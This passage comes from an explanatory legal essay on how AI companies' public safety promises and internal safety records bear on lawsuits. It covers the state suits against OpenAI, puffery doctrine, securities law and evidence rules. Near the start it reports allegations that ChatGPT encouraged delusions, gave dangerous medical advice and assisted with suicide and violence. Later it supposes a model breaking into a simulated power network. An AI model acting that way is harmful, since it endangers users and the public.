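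Eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that they accuse the company of telling the public that ChatGPT was safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Florida filed a similar suit in June. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

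### When a promise is puffery

Courts dismiss many claims over corporate promises because they consider the promises puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. A statement is more likely to support a legal claim if it describes a fact that someone could check.

In 2020 a federal appeals court in California upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit in which a video producer claimed that YouTube had falsely advertised itself as a home for free expression. The court treated YouTube's statements, such as "everyone deserves to have a voice", as opinion or puffery (*Prager University v. Google*).

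A federal judge in San Francisco reached the opposite result in 2015, when taxi companies sued Uber for false advertising. Uber had promised the "safest rides on the road" and said its driver checks were better than those for taxis. The judge let a claim over such statements proceed because customers could take them to mean that an Uber ride was measurably safer (*L.A. Taxi Cooperative v. Uber*).

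Securities law makes a similar distinction, but the test is whether a statement would matter to a reasonable investor. The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had policies for complying with the law and that integrity was important. In 2016 regulators stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. A federal appeals court dismissed the investors' suit in 2019 because the statements were too general to rely on (*Singh v. Cigna*).

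After a 2010 explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine, investors alleged that the company had misled them about its safety record. Massey had called safety a priority and published accident rates to support its claims. In 2012 a federal judge in West Virginia refused to dismiss the case, and the company that had bought Massey later agreed to settle it for $265 million.

By these standards, Anthropic's stated purpose, "the long-term benefit of humanity", would almost certainly be puffery in an advertisement. A court could check a statement that outside experts tested a model before its release, so that statement would not be puffery. OpenAI's mission probably would be, but the provision in its charter that directors consider only the mission on safety issues is more specific. If OpenAI told investors that its directors followed this rule, and records showed that they had based a release decision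 on a sales forecast, an investor might have a claim.

The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that investors who buy stock in a public offering can sue over a statement of opinion if the company did not hold that opinion, or misled them by leaving out important facts about its basis. If a company wrote that it believed its models posed little risk, but concealed that its own testers considered the tests useless, calling the statement an opinion might not protect the company.

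AI companies may defend their statements about safety as part of a public debate. California's Supreme Court limited that defence in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), which concerned Nike's public replies to criticism of conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court classed the replies as commercial speech, so the First Amendment did not protect false statements of fact in them. An article about AI safety could therefore be protected if the government punished the company for its opinions, but still be grounds for a lawsuit if it misdescribed the company's products to customers.

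Specific charter wording would help a Delaware judge, but once the company repeated it in public, it would also give consumers and investors a clearer promise to enforce. A company that wants to avoid their lawsuits therefore has some reason to keep its purpose vague.

### Safety records as evidence of knowledge

The records that protect directors in a stockholder suit can also help an injured person prove that the company knew of a danger. That knowledge can help prove negligence and can also lead to punitive damages, which California allows when a company's conscious disregard for other people's safety is blameworthy enough.

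Ford learned this from a lawsuit over the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness, and its engineers knew of fixes that would have cost a few dollars a car. A 1972 accident killed the driver of a Pinto and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. A California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981, relying heavily on what Ford's managers had known (*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*).

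In the earlier example, a board delayed a model for 60 days while engineers built a filter to block attacks on power companies. Its finance chief estimated that the filter would reduce the company's expected losses by about as much as the delay would cost. In a stockholder suit, this calculation shows that the directors considered the company's finances. If they had used it to reject the delay and a blackout had followed, a jury might have concluded that the company put a price on other people's safety and decided the filter was not worth the money.

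The calculation would look even worse if it counted only the company's own losses. The board's fuller minute also recorded that an attack could cut power to three million people. That entry helps prove that the directors considered the public, but a victim could also use it to help prove that the directors knew who was likely to be hurt.

Nolan quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might lack "sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Anthropic can cite the warning against investors who claim it hid the risk. But in their complaint of 12 November, the nonprofits quoted a version filed two days earlier as evidence that Anthropic understood how much harm it could cause.

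Such a warning is still much weaker evidence than a test result. A company that says AI might cause a disaster has not admitted a particular flaw in one of its models, just as a carmaker that admits cars can kill has not admitted that a fuel tank is defective. A report that a named model broke into a simulated power network gives a jury evidence of what could go wrong and when the company found out.

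Under section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, plaintiffs cannot use the precautions a company takes after an accident to prove that it was negligent beforehand. If a developer withdraws a model after an attack, for example, plaintiffs cannot use the withdrawal to prove negligence. The section does not exclude warnings and test results from before the accident, which plaintiffs usually need most.

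The company's risk depends mainly on what it did with the information. If the board held the model back until engineers had fixed the problem, a victim would struggle to use the test report to prove conscious disregard. If the board released the model unchanged, the same report might protect the directors in a stockholder suit but cause the company to lose a suit brought by the people it injured.
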